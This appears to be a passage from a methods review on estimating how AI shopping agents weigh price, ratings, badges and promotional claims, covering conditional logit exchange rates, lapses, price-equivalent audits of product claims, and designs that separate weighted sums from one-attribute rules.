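Allouah and colleagues analyzed the main ACES experiment with a conditional logit. They ran the experiment in August 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without built-in reasoning modes. It covered eight product categories: fitness watches, phone covers, mousepads, office lamps, staplers, toilet paper, toothpaste and washing machines. Each category had eight real listings, shown together on one page, and 500 randomly generated scenarios.

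In every scenario, the researchers shuffled the products and changed their prices and ratings as described in the previous section. They also multiplied each product's number of reviews by a random factor, which was between about 0.4 and 2.7 in two-thirds of cases. They gave one to four products a "Sponsored" badge, one of the others an "Overall Pick" badge, and one product with neither badge a scarcity notice such as "Only 3 Remaining". The final analysis covered 3,756 choices by Claude, 3,931 by GPT-4.1 and 3,953 by Gemini.

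The formula for a product's value was

V = position effects + badge effects + w₁ ln(price) + w₂ rating + w₃ ln(number of reviews) + product constant

Because price enters as a logarithm, 10% off toothpaste has the same effect as 10% off a washing machine. The product constant absorbs whatever stays the same about a listing, such as its brand and photo. The weights therefore come from how choices changed when the same product appeared at different prices and ratings, not from differences between cheap and expensive brands.

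The table gives the coefficients, with standard errors in parentheses. It leaves out the position effects, which the previous section covered.

| Attribute or badge | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln(price) | −1.623 (0.079) | −1.612 (0.083) | −2.190 (0.080) |
| Rating, per star | 4.913 (0.218) | 8.300 (0.269) | 5.388 (0.218) |
| ln(number of reviews) | 0.415 (0.023) | 0.739 (0.026) | 0.501 (0.023) |
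| "Overall Pick" | 1.060 (0.077) | 0.802 (0.083) | 1.897 (0.072) |
| "Sponsored" | −0.135 (0.068) | −0.248 (0.072) | −0.263 (0.067) |
| Scarcity notice | −0.076 (0.094) | −0.105 (0.099) | −0.342 (0.098) |

All three models were more likely to choose products with lower prices, higher ratings and more reviews. The scarcity notice had a clear effect only on Gemini, making it less likely to choose the product.

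#### From coefficients to exchange rates

Because price enters as a logarithm, the exchange rate comes out as a percentage of the price. Suppose a product's rating rises by 0.1 stars and its seller multiplies the price by m. The two changes cancel when

w₁ ln(m) + w₂ × 0.1 = 0, or m = exp(−0.1 × w₂ / w₁)

For Claude Sonnet 4, m is exp(4.913 × 0.1 / 1.623), or 1.354, so the seller could raise the price by about 35% and be chosen as often as before. For GPT-4.1, m is exp(8.300 × 0.1 / 1.612), or 1.673, a price increase of about 67%. On a $50 product, 0.1 stars would be worth about $18 with Claude Sonnet 4 and $34 with GPT-4.1. The next table applies the formula to other changes.

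| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | +35.4% | +67.3% | +27.9% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19.4% | +37.4% | +17.2% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | +92.2% | +64.5% | +137.8% |
| "Sponsored" badge | −8.0% | −14.3% | −11.3% |

Coefficients can also predict how often a model will choose a product. If a product has a 10% share of choices, its odds are 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. For Claude, raising the product's rating by 0.1 stars multiplies the odds by exp(0.4913) = 1.634, to 0.182. Its share is then 0.182/1.182, or 15.4%. The share rises to 20.3% for GPT-4.1 and 16.0% for Gemini.

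Shares and exchange rates can rank the models differently. The better rating raises a seller's share slightly more with Gemini than with Claude, but it makes up for a smaller price increase with Gemini, which also reacts more strongly to price. Someone forecasting sales needs the share, which depends on the noise as well as the weights. The exchange rate is the better measure of how much of one attribute a model gives up for another.

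Each exchange rate is one estimate divided by another, so it carries the error of both. If those errors are independent, the published standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 41% for Claude's exchange rate for 0.1 stars and 57% to 78% for GPT-4.1's. The gap between the models is therefore well beyond sampling error.

The formula is less reliable for large changes. For the 0.4-star gap between the headphones, it implies that Claude would accept a price 3.4 times as high. The experimenters rarely multiplied a price by more than about 1.8, so this figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the price response rather than on observed choices.

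#### Later runs and newer models

Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment in late September 2025. The coefficients for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 had barely changed, and Gemini's only significant change was a stronger preference for the top row. But newer models have since superseded all three, and some appear to treat price differently.

In *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026), models including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash chose products from images of shelves. When the prompt did not mention price, they chose by product, and price had little effect, although they could read the price tags on at least 99% of the shelves. When the researchers told them to shop on a tight budget, the price elasticity (the percentage change in a product's share for a 1% increase in its price) was −2.69 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and −2.28 for Qwen3.8-Flash. GPT-6 Luna responded more strongly than either.

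For comparison, the 2025 models in ACES had price elasticities of about −1.6 to −2.2 with no mention of a budget, since a coefficient on log price is roughly the elasticity of a product with a small share. The tasks differ too much to establish that default price sensitivity has fallen. But the results do show that a model's price weight can depend almost entirely on the kind of shopper the prompt implies. When it does, a single exchange rate for the model would be misleading.

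### When choices are too consistent

Maximum likelihood can't produce a finite weight for an attribute that predicts every choice. If a model always picks the cheaper product, a price weight of −10 fits the data well, −100 fits better, and −1,000 fits better still. Because no finite weight fits best, the software returns an error or an enormous coefficient with an enormous standard error.

Estimated weights become unstable even before choices are perfectly consistent. Suppose a model chooses between two identical products, one priced 10% higher, and picks the more expensive one in 1% of trials. Ignoring position effects, a conditional logit fitted to those trials alone would give a log-price coefficient of about −48. At 2%, the coefficient would be about −41, so changing one choice in a hundred shifts it by about 7.

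The product constants in ACES can fail in the same way, because a product the model never chooses has a constant of minus infinity. This probably explains why the analysis includes an average of only 6.4 to 6.9 products per page, although each page showed eight. Dropping those products is standard practice, but it removes the ones the model was least likely to choose.

The best remedy is to choose options that make the answers vary. To estimate the weights, Buchanan and Foster left out every pair of investments in which one had both a higher return and a lower risk. From the rest, an algorithm picked the 680 pairs that would give the most precise estimates of the two weights. Using logits, where they are available, avoids the problem because the gap between them is finite even when a thousand samples would all give the same answer.

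An exchange rate can also be unreliable when the price coefficient is near zero, because the ratio divides by that coefficient and becomes huge and unstable. In *PriceBench*, switching from plain text to a structured data format changed Phi-4 Mini's price coefficient from −0.80 to +0.03, with a standard error of 0.14. The benchmark reports no exchange rate for that case, since none is meaningful when a model's response to price is indistinguishable from zero.

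### Many trials on few products

Asking a model to choose between the same two products a thousand times shows more precisely how often it picks each one, but not how it would choose between other products. A standard conditional logit treats all thousand choices as independent evidence, so its standard error is much too small for describing the model's shopping in general.

If a study runs m trials on each pair of products and a share ρ of the variation in choices comes from differences between pairs, its N trials carry only as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 100 trials on each of six pairs and a ρ of 0.1, the study's 600 trials carry about as much information as 55 independent ones.

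One solution is to compute standard errors that allow choices within the same group to resemble one another, as Cherep and colleagues did for their 80,000 trials. Another is to resample whole groups. *PriceBench* resampled its 450 hotel pairs 500 times, keeping all the choices about a pair together, and estimated the weights again each time. The ranking of models by price sensitivity hardly changed. But the intervals for two models' exchange rates overlapped in 42 of 190 comparisons, so many models ranked next to each other may not really differ.

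Neither method works well with only a handful of groups. ACES varied its attributes in every scenario, which is better than repeating identical pages, but it used only 64 products. It also estimated one set of weights for all eight categories. If Claude values an extra 0.1 stars more in a washing machine than in toothpaste, its 35% figure is an average over these eight categories, and other categories might give a different figure. Adding products and categories would help more than adding trials.

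### What an additive formula hides

The weighted sum assumes that an attribute has the same weight whatever the other attributes are, but ACES contains evidence against this. Claude Sonnet 4's coefficients imply that, if one of eight otherwise identical products had a 1% discount, Claude would choose it about 13% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. In the test with one right answer, it chose the discounted product 99.5% of the time.

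Price evidently matters far more to Claude when nothing else separates the products. Cherep and colleagues found the same pattern in ABxLab, where equalizing the ratings sharply increased price sensitivity and made some models' choices almost deterministic. The weight on price may grow when ratings are equal, which would be an interaction between the attributes. Alternatively, the weights may stay the same while the noise shrinks, because otherwise identical products leave fewer unmeasured features to influence the choice. Only an interaction would change the exchange rate.

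To tell these apart, a researcher can estimate the weights separately on trials with small and large rating gaps and compare the ratios, or add a term for price multiplied by rating to the formula. If the exchange rate differs between the two sets of trials, that suggests an interaction, and the researcher should report a rate for each set instead of one average.

Estimating the weight of price also requires an assumption about how its effect changes as prices rise. A linear price term gives a $20 discount the same effect on a $100 room and an $800 room, whereas a logarithmic term gives equal percentage discounts the same effect. Of the 21 models in *PriceBench* that responded to price, ten fitted the linear form better, ten fitted the logarithmic form better, and one fitted both equally well. Estimating a separate value for each tenth of the price distribution revealed patterns that neither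 form can describe. Price did not affect the choices of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma3 4B up to about $200, but above that they were less likely to choose more expensive rooms. GPT-5.4 Nano preferred rooms in the second-cheapest tenth to those in the cheapest, perhaps because it took very low prices as a sign of poor quality.

Changing the functional form from logarithmic to linear raised the ratio of the highest exchange rate to the lowest from 15.6 to 31.4, but left the models in almost the same order. The rankings are therefore safer to report than the exact rates.

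The conditional logit also implies that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on which other options are offered, since everything except V_A and V_B cancels from P(A)/P(B). Buchanan and Foster tested this by adding a third investment that was worse than the other two in both return and risk. None of the twelve models fully passed. On their index, where 1 means no change in the odds, scores ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, whose odds changed by a factor of about 15. The models' rankings of the investments were mostly stable, but the strength of their preferences was not, and a conditional logit uses both.

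### Lapses

A language model may misread the page or overlook an option, and then pick more or less at random, regardless of the attributes. Such lapses are equally likely whether the options are close or far apart, while the noise in a conditional logit mostly affects close choices. If one of two options leads by 6 in utility, a conditional logit predicts that the chooser will pick the other only 0.25% of the time.

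If the fitted model doesn't allow for lapses, a few glaring errors shrink the estimated weights. This can distort the exchange rate between attributes when some vary more than others. Suppose an agent's true weights are −0.05 per dollar and 4 per star, and it picks at random in 4% of trials. In half the trials the two products differ only in price, by $12, and in the other half only in rating, by 1.5 stars.

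| | Price trials | Rating trials |
|---|---|---|
| True lead of the better product | 0.6 | 6 |
| Share choosing it, without lapses | 64.6% | 99.8% |
| Share choosing it, with lapses | 64.0% | 97.8% |
| Lead that a conditional logit infers | 0.57 | 3.78 |
| Inferred weight | −0.048 per dollar | 2.52 per star |

The lapses barely affect the price weight but cut the rating weight by more than a third. The estimated exchange rate falls from $80 to about $53 per star, although the agent's preferences have not changed.

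Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate the lapse rate along with the weights. They studied games in which players trade their own earnings against those of a partner and the environment, and their full model also covers limited planning and a tendency to repeat earlier moves. For one-off choices it reduces to

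P(j) = (1 − λ) × exp(bV_j) / (exp(bV_1) + … + exp(bV_n)) + λ/n

where λ is the lapse rate, n is the number of options and b is the precision, or how closely choices follow the weighted sum when there is no lapse. With probability λ the chooser picks at random, and otherwise it follows a conditional logit. Since b and the size of the weights would have the same effect, the researchers forced the absolute values of the three main weights to add up to 1. In a shopping study, setting the weight on price to −1 per dollar would do the same job, and every other weight would then be an exchange rate in dollars.

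For each game, Abels and colleagues ran 100 scenarios ten times each and another 400 once, with Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B at a temperature of 0.6. The repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary on the same scenario, while the single runs cover more situations.

The same design would help to tell lapses from interactions in a shopping experiment. If an agent faces the same choice ten times and always picks a product that the formula ranks low, it is not lapsing, and the formula is probably missing an interaction or another attribute. If it picks that product only once, noise or a lapse is more likely. Errors point to a lapse if they are just as common when one product is far better, so the experiment needs some easy choices as well as close ones. It also needs a temperature above zero, because at zero a model gives nearly the same answer every time and even a misreading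 would look like a preference.

In the games, estimating preferences and decision errors together predicted choices in new scenarios better than assuming that the models almost always took the best action. That comparison removed lapses, ordinary noise and planning limits at once, so it doesn't show how much the lapse rate alone contributed. Abels and colleagues also caution that different combinations of preferences and errors can fit the same choices. Modeling lapses as uniformly random choices is a further simplification for shopping agents, which may instead pick the first product in the list when they lapse.

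## Measuring the price that offsets a product claim

A seller can influence an agent's choice without changing the price or rating by adding a claim such as "Our best-selling model" to the product description. A claim's effect is usually measured by comparing how often a model picks the product with and without it. This works for weak claims but not for strong ones. If the model picks the product 99% of the time with one claim and 100% with another, the two claims look equally strong, although one may be far more powerful. More trials would not help, because both rates are already at or near the maximum.

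Buecheler and colleagues observed this ceiling with GPT-4o. They offered it pairs of products with the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications. When one description ended with "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers", GPT-4o picked that product in all 144 trials. When the added sentence was "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing", it still picked that product 99% of the time, so choice rates show almost no difference in how persuasive the two sentences are.

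The same thing happens with other ways of steering a choice. In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) had agents buy groceries on a simulated website, using three decision models that choose among given options without writing text. When the site preselected one of two products, the models bought it 97.5%, 99.4% and 99.9% of the time, compared with 47% to 49% without the preselection. These figures show that preselection works, but not how much extra the user might pay because of it. A conditional logit doesn't solve the problem either, since a claim that wins every choice has no finite weight.

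### Raising the price until the choice splits

In October 2026, Buecheler and colleagues proposed raising the price of the product with the claim until the model picks it only half the time. The premium at that point is the claim's price-equivalent. If a model is evenly split between $147 headphones with a claim and matching $130 headphones without it, the claim offsets a premium of $17, or about 13%.

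The main audit used six pairs of headphones, priced from $60 to $200, and six pairs of coffee machines, priced from $50 to $300. Each trial added the claim to one product in a pair and set that product's price 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 or 26% above the other's. Each pair went through 24 trials at each premium, counterbalanced for the products' positions and for which one carried the claim. Testing one claim in one category therefore took 6 × 8 × 24 = 1,152 of the audit's 113,472 trials.

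If S(g) is the share of trials in which the model picks the product with the claim at premium g, averaged over pairs and layouts, then

price-equivalent = the smallest g at which S(g) ≤ 1/2

The crossing usually falls between two of the premiums, so the researchers draw a straight line between them. Suppose a model picks the product 60% of the time at a 12% premium and 45% at 18%. The share has to fall by 10 of those 15 points to reach 50%, which puts the crossing two-thirds of the way along:

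12 + 6 × (60 − 50) / (60 − 45) = 16%

This method requires no assumption about the overall shape of the curve. A logistic curve fitted to all eight premiums can be inaccurate when many of the choice rates are close to 100%, but here the two methods agreed to within about 3 points wherever the curve crossed 50%.

An earlier measure also expressed claims in terms of price, but less directly. Chu and Hou (2026, *Incumbent Advantage*) had three models choose between skincare products from a well-known brand and from invented brands. When the specifications were identical, the models chose an invented brand about 4% of the time. Adding an appeal to authority, such as a made-up clinical trial, raised that to 73%. In a separate experiment, they gave the invented brand a discount instead and found that about 15% off would have the same effect. But even with larger discounts, the models chose the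 invented brand only around 80% of the time, so this method can't assign a price to a claim that raises the rate above that. Putting the claim and the price in the same trial avoids the problem, because a higher price can lower even a 100% choice rate.

### What the claims were worth to GPT-4o

Buecheler and colleagues ran their full set of claims on GPT-4o in July 2026. The table gives the main results.

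| Sentence added to the product | Chosen at equal price (headphones) | Price-equivalent, headphones | Price-equivalent, coffee machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 67% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 70% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 100% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
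| "Recommended by audio experts." ("coffee experts" for coffee machines) | 100% | 19.8% | 21.6% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | 99% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (other product: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 72% | 22.3% | over 26% |

In six conditions, the headphones with the claim won at least 95% of choices at equal price. Five of these conditions are in the table, and the sixth compared the 10,000-customer claim with a neutral sentence of similar length. The price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. It took a premium of about 2% to offset the serial number and almost 13% to offset the 10,000-customer claim.

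The two measures can rank claims differently by strength. At equal price, GPT-4o chose the product with the scarcity claim ("Only a few left in stock") 95% of the time and the one with the gain/loss wording ("9 out of 10 buyers keep it") 72% of the time. But a price premium of 1.6% offset the scarcity claim, while offsetting the gain/loss wording took 22.3%. The preference for the gain wording was less consistent than the preference for scarce products, but it faded more slowly as the price rose.

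GPT-4o responded strongly to whether the sentence mentioned keeping or returning the product. This gain/loss result is a framing effect, because both sentences describe the same return rate. Changing the number format had almost no effect. Replacing "25%" with "1 in 4" in "Chosen by 25% of shoppers in this category", or a rating of 4.8 out of 5 with 9.6 out of 10, had a price-equivalent of 0.0% for headphones and at most 0.2% for coffee machines.

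The content of a claim mattered more than its length. The 10,000-customer claim was still worth 10.6% when the other product had a neutral sentence of similar length. The claim's relevance to the product also mattered. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine, compared with 21.6% for coffee experts.

To test whether claims reinforce one another, the researchers combined milder versions of the popularity, expert and scarcity claims. They found no clear interaction, but the uncertainty was large. For the expert and scarcity claims together, the combined effect could have been anywhere from 6 points below the sum of the separate effects to 15 points above it.

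In another test, the researchers measured nine claims on each of five headphone pairs, then retested the claim with the highest price-equivalent for each pair in new trials. The selected claims, all expert endorsements, beat the average of the nine by 13.3 points. The ranking therefore held up well enough to be useful, including to a seller choosing the most effective claim.

### Pull divided by price sensitivity

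A price-equivalent depends on two things: how strongly the claim attracts the model, and how strongly the model reacts to price. Suppose the claim adds δ to a product's value and each percentage point of extra price subtracts λ. The two products tie when δ − λg = 0, so

price-equivalent = δ / λ

If a claim has a pull of 2 on two models, and each percentage point of added price offsets 0.2 of that pull in one model and 0.05 in the other, the claim's price-equivalents are 10% and 40%. The 40% figure is four times as large because that model is less sensitive to price, even though the claim sways both models equally.

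Buecheler and colleagues therefore also ran trials with identical products and no claims. The second column below repeats the results at a 10% price gap, and the other columns give price-equivalents for headphones.

| Model | Picks the pricier of two identical products | 10,000 customers | #1, 100,000 customers | Experts | Scarcity | Gain/loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 12.9% | 21.4% | 19.8% | 1.6% | 22.3% |
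| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 10.4% | 14.0% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 1.8% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 0 or less | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 9.8% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 13.4% | 15.1% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Nova Micro | 44% | over 110% | over 110% | 1.9% | 1.2% | over 110% |
| Jev | 0% | 2.0% | 15.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Nova Micro is the clearest case where insensitivity to price can be mistaken for the effect of a claim. It hardly reacts to price even without a claim. With the strongest claims, it chose the product about 70% of the time even at more than double the price, but this is little evidence that the claims persuaded it.

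GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are easier to compare, since both almost always reject the more expensive of two identical products. GPT-4o's figure for the expert claim is twelve times Sonnet's, probably because the claim affects Sonnet's choices less. At equal prices, Sonnet chose the endorsed product 75% of the time, while GPT-4o always did. Buecheler and colleagues attribute Sonnet's low figure to its strong reaction to price, but GPT-4o reacts just as strongly when there is no claim.

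Price sensitivity can also change from claim to claim within one model. In GPT-4o, an extra percentage point of price lowered the log-odds of a choice by about 1.1 with no claim, 0.3 with the 10,000-customer claim and 0.1 with the gain/loss wording. A pull of 2 would offset a price increase of 1.8% at the 1.1 rate and 20% at the 0.1 rate. The high price-equivalent of the gain/loss wording may therefore come largely from a weaker reaction to price rather than an unusually strong pull.

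The prompt can also change the result. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to ignore position and prioritize price, the agents reacted more strongly to price and gave less weight to the "Overall Pick" badge. Both changes would lower the badge's price-equivalent.

#### A decision model

Jev, in the last row, is a decision model from TypeSafe AI. It returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reports that Jev came out on September 15, 2026, and that its architecture and training data are not public. Buecheler and colleagues tested version 1.13 on September 30. TypeSafe has since released version 1.14, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026).

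Jev showed the same ceiling effect. For headphones, four conditions won every equal-price choice but had price-equivalents from 1.5% to 16.6%, so the problem isn't specific to models that write text. Jev was as sensitive to price as GPT-4o but responded quite differently to product claims. An expert endorsement was worth only 1.5%, and only the strongest of the four popularity claims was worth more than 2%. Jev never chose a coffee machine that audio experts recommended when the prices were equal.

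Jev's results also depended heavily on presentation. The claim of 100,000 customers outweighed a price difference of more than 26% when the product with the claim came first, but only up to 4.2% when it came second. When the researchers sent the product cards as structured data instead of text, the price difference needed to offset the 10,000-customer claim rose from 2.0% to 10.8%.

The gain/loss wording had a price-equivalent of zero for Jev, which picked whichever product came first when prices were equal. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) found that a choice can stay the same while the probabilities behind it move. In a classic choice between a sure outcome and a gamble, describing the outcomes as losses hardly changed Jev's picks but raised the probability it assigned to choosing the gamble by 34 points. In an adapted version of the task, that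 probability fell by 11 points. There is no sign of a similar shift in the shopping audit, where price-equivalents calculated from Jev's probabilities were close to those based on its choices.

### How precise the percentages are

Some price-equivalents are only bounds (censored values), so they can't be averaged or ranked as if they were exact measurements. "Over 26%" means the model still favored the product at the highest premium tested. "0 or less" means the model picked the product less than half the time even at equal price. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the scarce product in only 19% of equal-price trials. Finding the discount that would offset the scarcity claim would require testing that product at lower prices, which the researchers did not do.

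Each category also had only six pairs of products, and results varied widely between pairs. GPT-4o's overall figure for the 10,000-customer claim was 12.9%, but individual pairs ranged from 10% to more than 26%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall figure was 1.8%, while the median pair's was 10%. The overall figure comes from the average of the pairs' curves, so a few pairs in which the model switches to the cheaper product at a small premium can pull that average below 50% at a low premium. Confidence intervals based on six pairs are also likely to be too narrow.

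Changing the wording of the request shifted the figures too. Across four versions, GPT-4o's price-equivalent ranged from 10.2% to 17.7% for the 10,000-customer claim and from 16.4% to 24.7% for the 100,000-customer claim. The four popularity claims stayed in the same order in every version, but in one version the 10,000-customer claim ranked above the gain/loss wording. In a smaller test on one pair, twelve truthful rewrites of the same description gave price-equivalents from 2.3% to 8.0%. Buecheler and colleagues conclude that the rankings and rough sizes are reliable but the exact percentages are not. They also treat anything below 3% as too small to measure well.

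A claim's measured value also depends on the other product's description. Jev was less likely to choose a product described with the neutral sentence that served as the length control, so the 10,000-customer claim was worth 16.6% against that sentence but only 2.0% against no sentence. In a real shop, competitors may make the same claim. Chu and Hou found that a well-known brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20% when one of nine invented brands used authority wording, but recovered to 94% when all nine used it. Choices can also change when the page offers more than two products, as *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found for Jev in a classification task.

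### When a claim deserves weight

A high price-equivalent doesn't by itself show that a model has made a mistake. If a product really is a best seller, that is some evidence of its quality, and a sensible buyer might pay more for it. But the gain and loss wordings contain the same information, so a buyer whose agent pays 22% more for "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" gets nothing for the extra money.

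GPT-4o's response to the popularity claims is partly defensible. In the study's sample prompt, both products already show 4,400 ratings, so "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" adds almost no information, and GPT-4o gave it almost no weight. The next claim raises the number to 10,000 and adds a best-seller label, so the experiment can't show which change caused the jump from 1.3% to 12.9%.

How much weight a claim deserves also depends on whether it is true. Buecheler and colleagues did not tell the models who had verified the claims, and GPT-4o gave almost 20% to experts the listing did not name. Chu and Hou invented their clinical evidence, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the product with that evidence 55% of the time, GPT-4o mini 69% and Gemini 3 Flash 99%. Stronger versions of the same claims raised GPT-4o mini's rate to 93% but cut Claude's to 9%, which suggests that Claude discounts claims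 that sound too good to be true.

No one appears to have repeated the price-equivalent audit on newer general-purpose models. Promotional text still affects some of them. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, a "SPECIAL" sign on a shelf multiplied purchases by 1.4 across simulated shoppers running on Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-Flash. That was close to the effect of displays in two American retailers' sales data, but it measures the change in how often shoppers bought the product rather than the price that would offset the sign.

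## Telling a one-attribute rule from a weighted sum

An exchange rate or price-equivalent is meaningful only if the model trades one attribute against another. It is hard to check whether the model does this because a one-attribute rule and a weighted sum often pick the same product.

### Why good predictions prove little

Suppose headphones differ only in whether they have noise cancelling, a folding frame and a carrying case, in that order of importance. Take-the-best finds the most important attribute that only one of two products has, and picks that product. A weighted sum with weights of 4, 2 and 1 makes the same choice in all 28 pairs of the eight possible products, because each weight is larger than the sum of the weights below it. If take-the-best predicts every choice a model makes between these products, so does this weighted sum, and the choices give no reason to prefer either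 rule.

The weights don't have to be that uneven. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the weighted sum disagrees with take-the-best on only one of the 28 pairs, in which one product has only noise cancelling and the other has only the frame and the case. Take-the-best would therefore predict 96% of the choices of a chooser that weighs all three attributes. Tallying disagrees with take-the-best on that same pair, results in a tie on six others, and agrees on the remaining 21.

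The problem also arises with attributes that vary by degree. Cao and colleagues simulated choosers that followed a lexicographic semiorder, which is a noncompensatory rule, and tested how well four statistical methods predicted their choices. With four attributes and no more than 100 choices to learn from, the best method was a generalized additive model, which is compensatory because it estimates a curve for each attribute and adds up the results.

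Researchers can do better by choosing pairs on which the rules disagree, as the theory-finding system built by Jagadish and colleagues does. In one demonstration, simulated participants used a weighted sum, while the system started with two theories, take-the-best and tallying. It designed pairs on which those theories predicted opposite choices, found that the participants' choices fell between the predictions, and proposed a weighted sum instead. The system needed 20 rounds of experiments to find a theory that behaved like single-attribute choosers, though five rounds were enough for four other unusual rules.

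### Building diagnostic pairs

Graded attributes such as price and rating allow a sharper test, because the size of each difference can change. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) describes the key case: an option is slightly worse on the most important attribute and much better on the second, and a lexicographic chooser still rejects it. To create this case, a researcher can hold a small rating advantage fixed, say 4.5 stars against 4.4, and keep raising the price of the better-rated product. Under a weighted sum, the choice flips once

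price gap > exchange rate × rating gap

If a chooser using a weighted sum values one star at $80, a lead of 0.1 stars is worth $8, so it switches to the cheaper product once the price gap exceeds $8. A chooser that goes by rating first picks the higher-rated product however large the price gap is.

If a model consistently switches to the cheaper product over repeated trials once the price gap is large enough, it isn't following a strict rating-first rule. Not switching is weaker evidence because it only sets a lower bound on the exchange rate between price and rating. A model that still chooses the better-rated headphones when they cost $60 more may be following a rating-first rule, or it may be trading at $700 per star. Researchers therefore have to widen the price gap until no plausible exchange rate could justify choosing the better-rated pair.

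Testing for other rules requires other pairs of products. In the table below, H is the higher-rated product and L is the lower-rated one. Battery life is 30 hours unless stated. In the weighted sum, a star is worth $80 and an hour of battery life is worth 50 cents. The semiorder picks the cheaper product if the ratings differ by less than 0.2 stars, and the higher-rated one otherwise. The cutoff rule, a form of elimination by aspects, removes products priced above $100 and then those rated below 4.3 stars.

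| Pair | H | L | Weighted sum | Rating first | Price first | Semiorder | Cutoffs | Tallying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60, 4.5 stars | $60, 4.2 stars | H | H | H | H | H | H |
| 2 | $64, 4.5 stars | $60, 4.4 stars | H | H | L | L | Tie | Tie |
| 3 | $90, 4.5 stars | $60, 4.4 stars | L | H | L | L | Tie | Tie |
| 4 | $90, 4.5 stars | $60, 4.0 stars | H | H | L | H | H | Tie |
| 5 | $160, 4.5 stars | $60, 4.0 stars | L | H | L | H | L | Tie |
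| 6 | $104, 4.5 stars | $96, 4.0 stars | H | H | L | H | L | Tie |
| 7 | $62, 4.5 stars, 30 hours | $60, 4.0 stars, 31 hours | H | H | L | H | H | L |

Pair 1 is a check with one right answer. Each rule produces a different pattern of choices over the other six pairs, so these seven choices would show which rule a chooser used, provided it followed one of these rules exactly and without noise.

A real model's weights and thresholds are unknown, though, and a weighted sum at $500 per star would pick H in all seven rows, just as the rating-first rule does. Each pair therefore has to be tested at a series of prices. If H's price in pair 3 rose above $110, the weighted sum would stop picking H, because 0.1 stars is worth only $50 at that rate, while the rating-first rule would still pick it.

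Varying the rating gap as well as the price gap separates a weighted sum from a semiorder. Under a weighted sum, doubling the rating gap doubles the price gap at which the choice flips. Under a semiorder, the model picks the cheaper product when the rating gap is below a threshold and the better-rated product when it is above, regardless of the price gap.

A researcher can test for a price cutoff by adding the same amount, such as $50, to both prices. A model that weighs price linearly will make the same choice as before. A model that responds to the logarithm of price will be more willing to pay the difference, which is now a smaller percentage of the price. A model with a cutoff may reject the more expensive product if the increase pushes its price past the cutoff.

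### What ABxLab found

Cherep and colleagues ran the largest experiment on this question, testing 17 models from 2024 and 2025 in the ABxLab web shop. They told each agent to add the best product from the open tabs to the cart. The agent read the text and code of each page, wrote down its reasoning and notes before every action, and could take at most ten actions.

The main set contained 50 pairs of products from the same category. Within each pair, the ratings, which the shop shows as percentages, differed by at most 10 points, and the more expensive product cost at most 50% more. The researchers assembled 50 new pairs for the trials with equal ratings and reused them for the trials with equal prices.

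They also tested ten product claims. Two were appeals to authority (leading experts in the field and the review site Wirecutter), two were about popularity ("best seller" and 50,000 customers), and two were about scarcity (an offer ending within the hour and a limited edition). Two were warnings that a newer version existed or that the sale was final. The last two were free shipping and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free". For each pair and claim, the researchers ran one trial without the claim and one with the claim on each product, for a total of 1,500 trials per model and set. Thirty people recruited online made 50 choices each on the main set, covering the same 1,500 trials.

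The table shows how many percentage points each advantage added to the probability of choosing a product. Each of the two warnings raised the probability of choosing the product without it. In a choice between two products, an effect of 30 points corresponds to a split of about 65 to 35, and 93 points to about 97 to 3. Parentheses mark effects that were not statistically significant.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Claim | Claim, equal ratings | Claim, equal ratings and prices |
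|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | (7.8) | (9.0) | 13.3 | (0.7) | −8.0 | (−5.7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | (20.4) | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 61.0 | 24.2 | 33.4 | 18.7 | 29.1 | 38.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1 | 21.2 | 55.2 | 30.5 | 25.8 | 35.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.2 | 32.4 | 61.7 | 30.0 | 41.8 | 57.2 |
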